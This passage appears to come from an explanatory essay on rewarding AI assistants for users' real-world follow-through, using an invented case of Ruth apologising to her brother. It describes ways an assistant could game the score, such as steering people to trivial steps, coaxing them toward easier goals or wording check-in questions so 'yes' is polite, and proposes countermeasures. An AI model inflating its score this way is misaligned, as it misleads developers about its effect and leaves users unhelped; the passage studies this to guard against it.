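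Delayed results are also weak evidence about any single conversation. If 50 people in 100 apologise after a good conversation and 40 would have done so anyway, rewarding every conversation that came before an apology rewards at least 40 that made no difference. Developers would do better to assign people to versions of the assistant at random, compare the versions' average results, and reward the better version rather than individual conversations.

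### How a follow-through score goes wrong

Once developers train an assistant on follow-through, Goodhart's law applies to that measure too. The easiest way to raise the score is to steer people towards steps they can hardly fail to take.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assistant helps 100 people plan to ring someone and apologise, and 50 do. Another assistant suggests that a similar group of 100 start by finding the phone number. Ninety find it, and 35 of them eventually ring. The second assistant has the higher share of people who completed their step, 90% against 50%, but it led to 15 fewer apologies.

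Luettgau and colleagues' ratings of consequence, reversibility and time would not fit Ruth's case well if a grader used them to identify trivial steps. Their instructions list "simple communication" among the least consequential actions, and an apology by phone might take five minutes. Three evenings spent writing a letter she never sends would score higher for time. Rewarding consequence would be worse still, because cutting off her brother for good is more consequential than phoning him.

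Fixing the goal before the conversation begins is safer. If Ruth writes, "I want to apologise to my brother," only the apology counts, however many smaller steps the assistant suggests. If she changes her goal during the conversation, the developer should record both versions, so an assistant can't improve its score by talking people into easier goals.

An assistant could still inflate its score by asking about Sunday only when Ruth sounded confident, wording the question so that "yes" was the polite answer, or encouraging people who seemed unlikely to act to say they had decided against it. A developer can prevent much of this by having a separate program send everyone the same question and by subtracting the rate in a group that had a neutral chat. The developer should also keep a random sample of checked outcomes out of training. If the score keeps rising while verified apologies do not,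 the assistant is learning to raise its score instead of helping people act.
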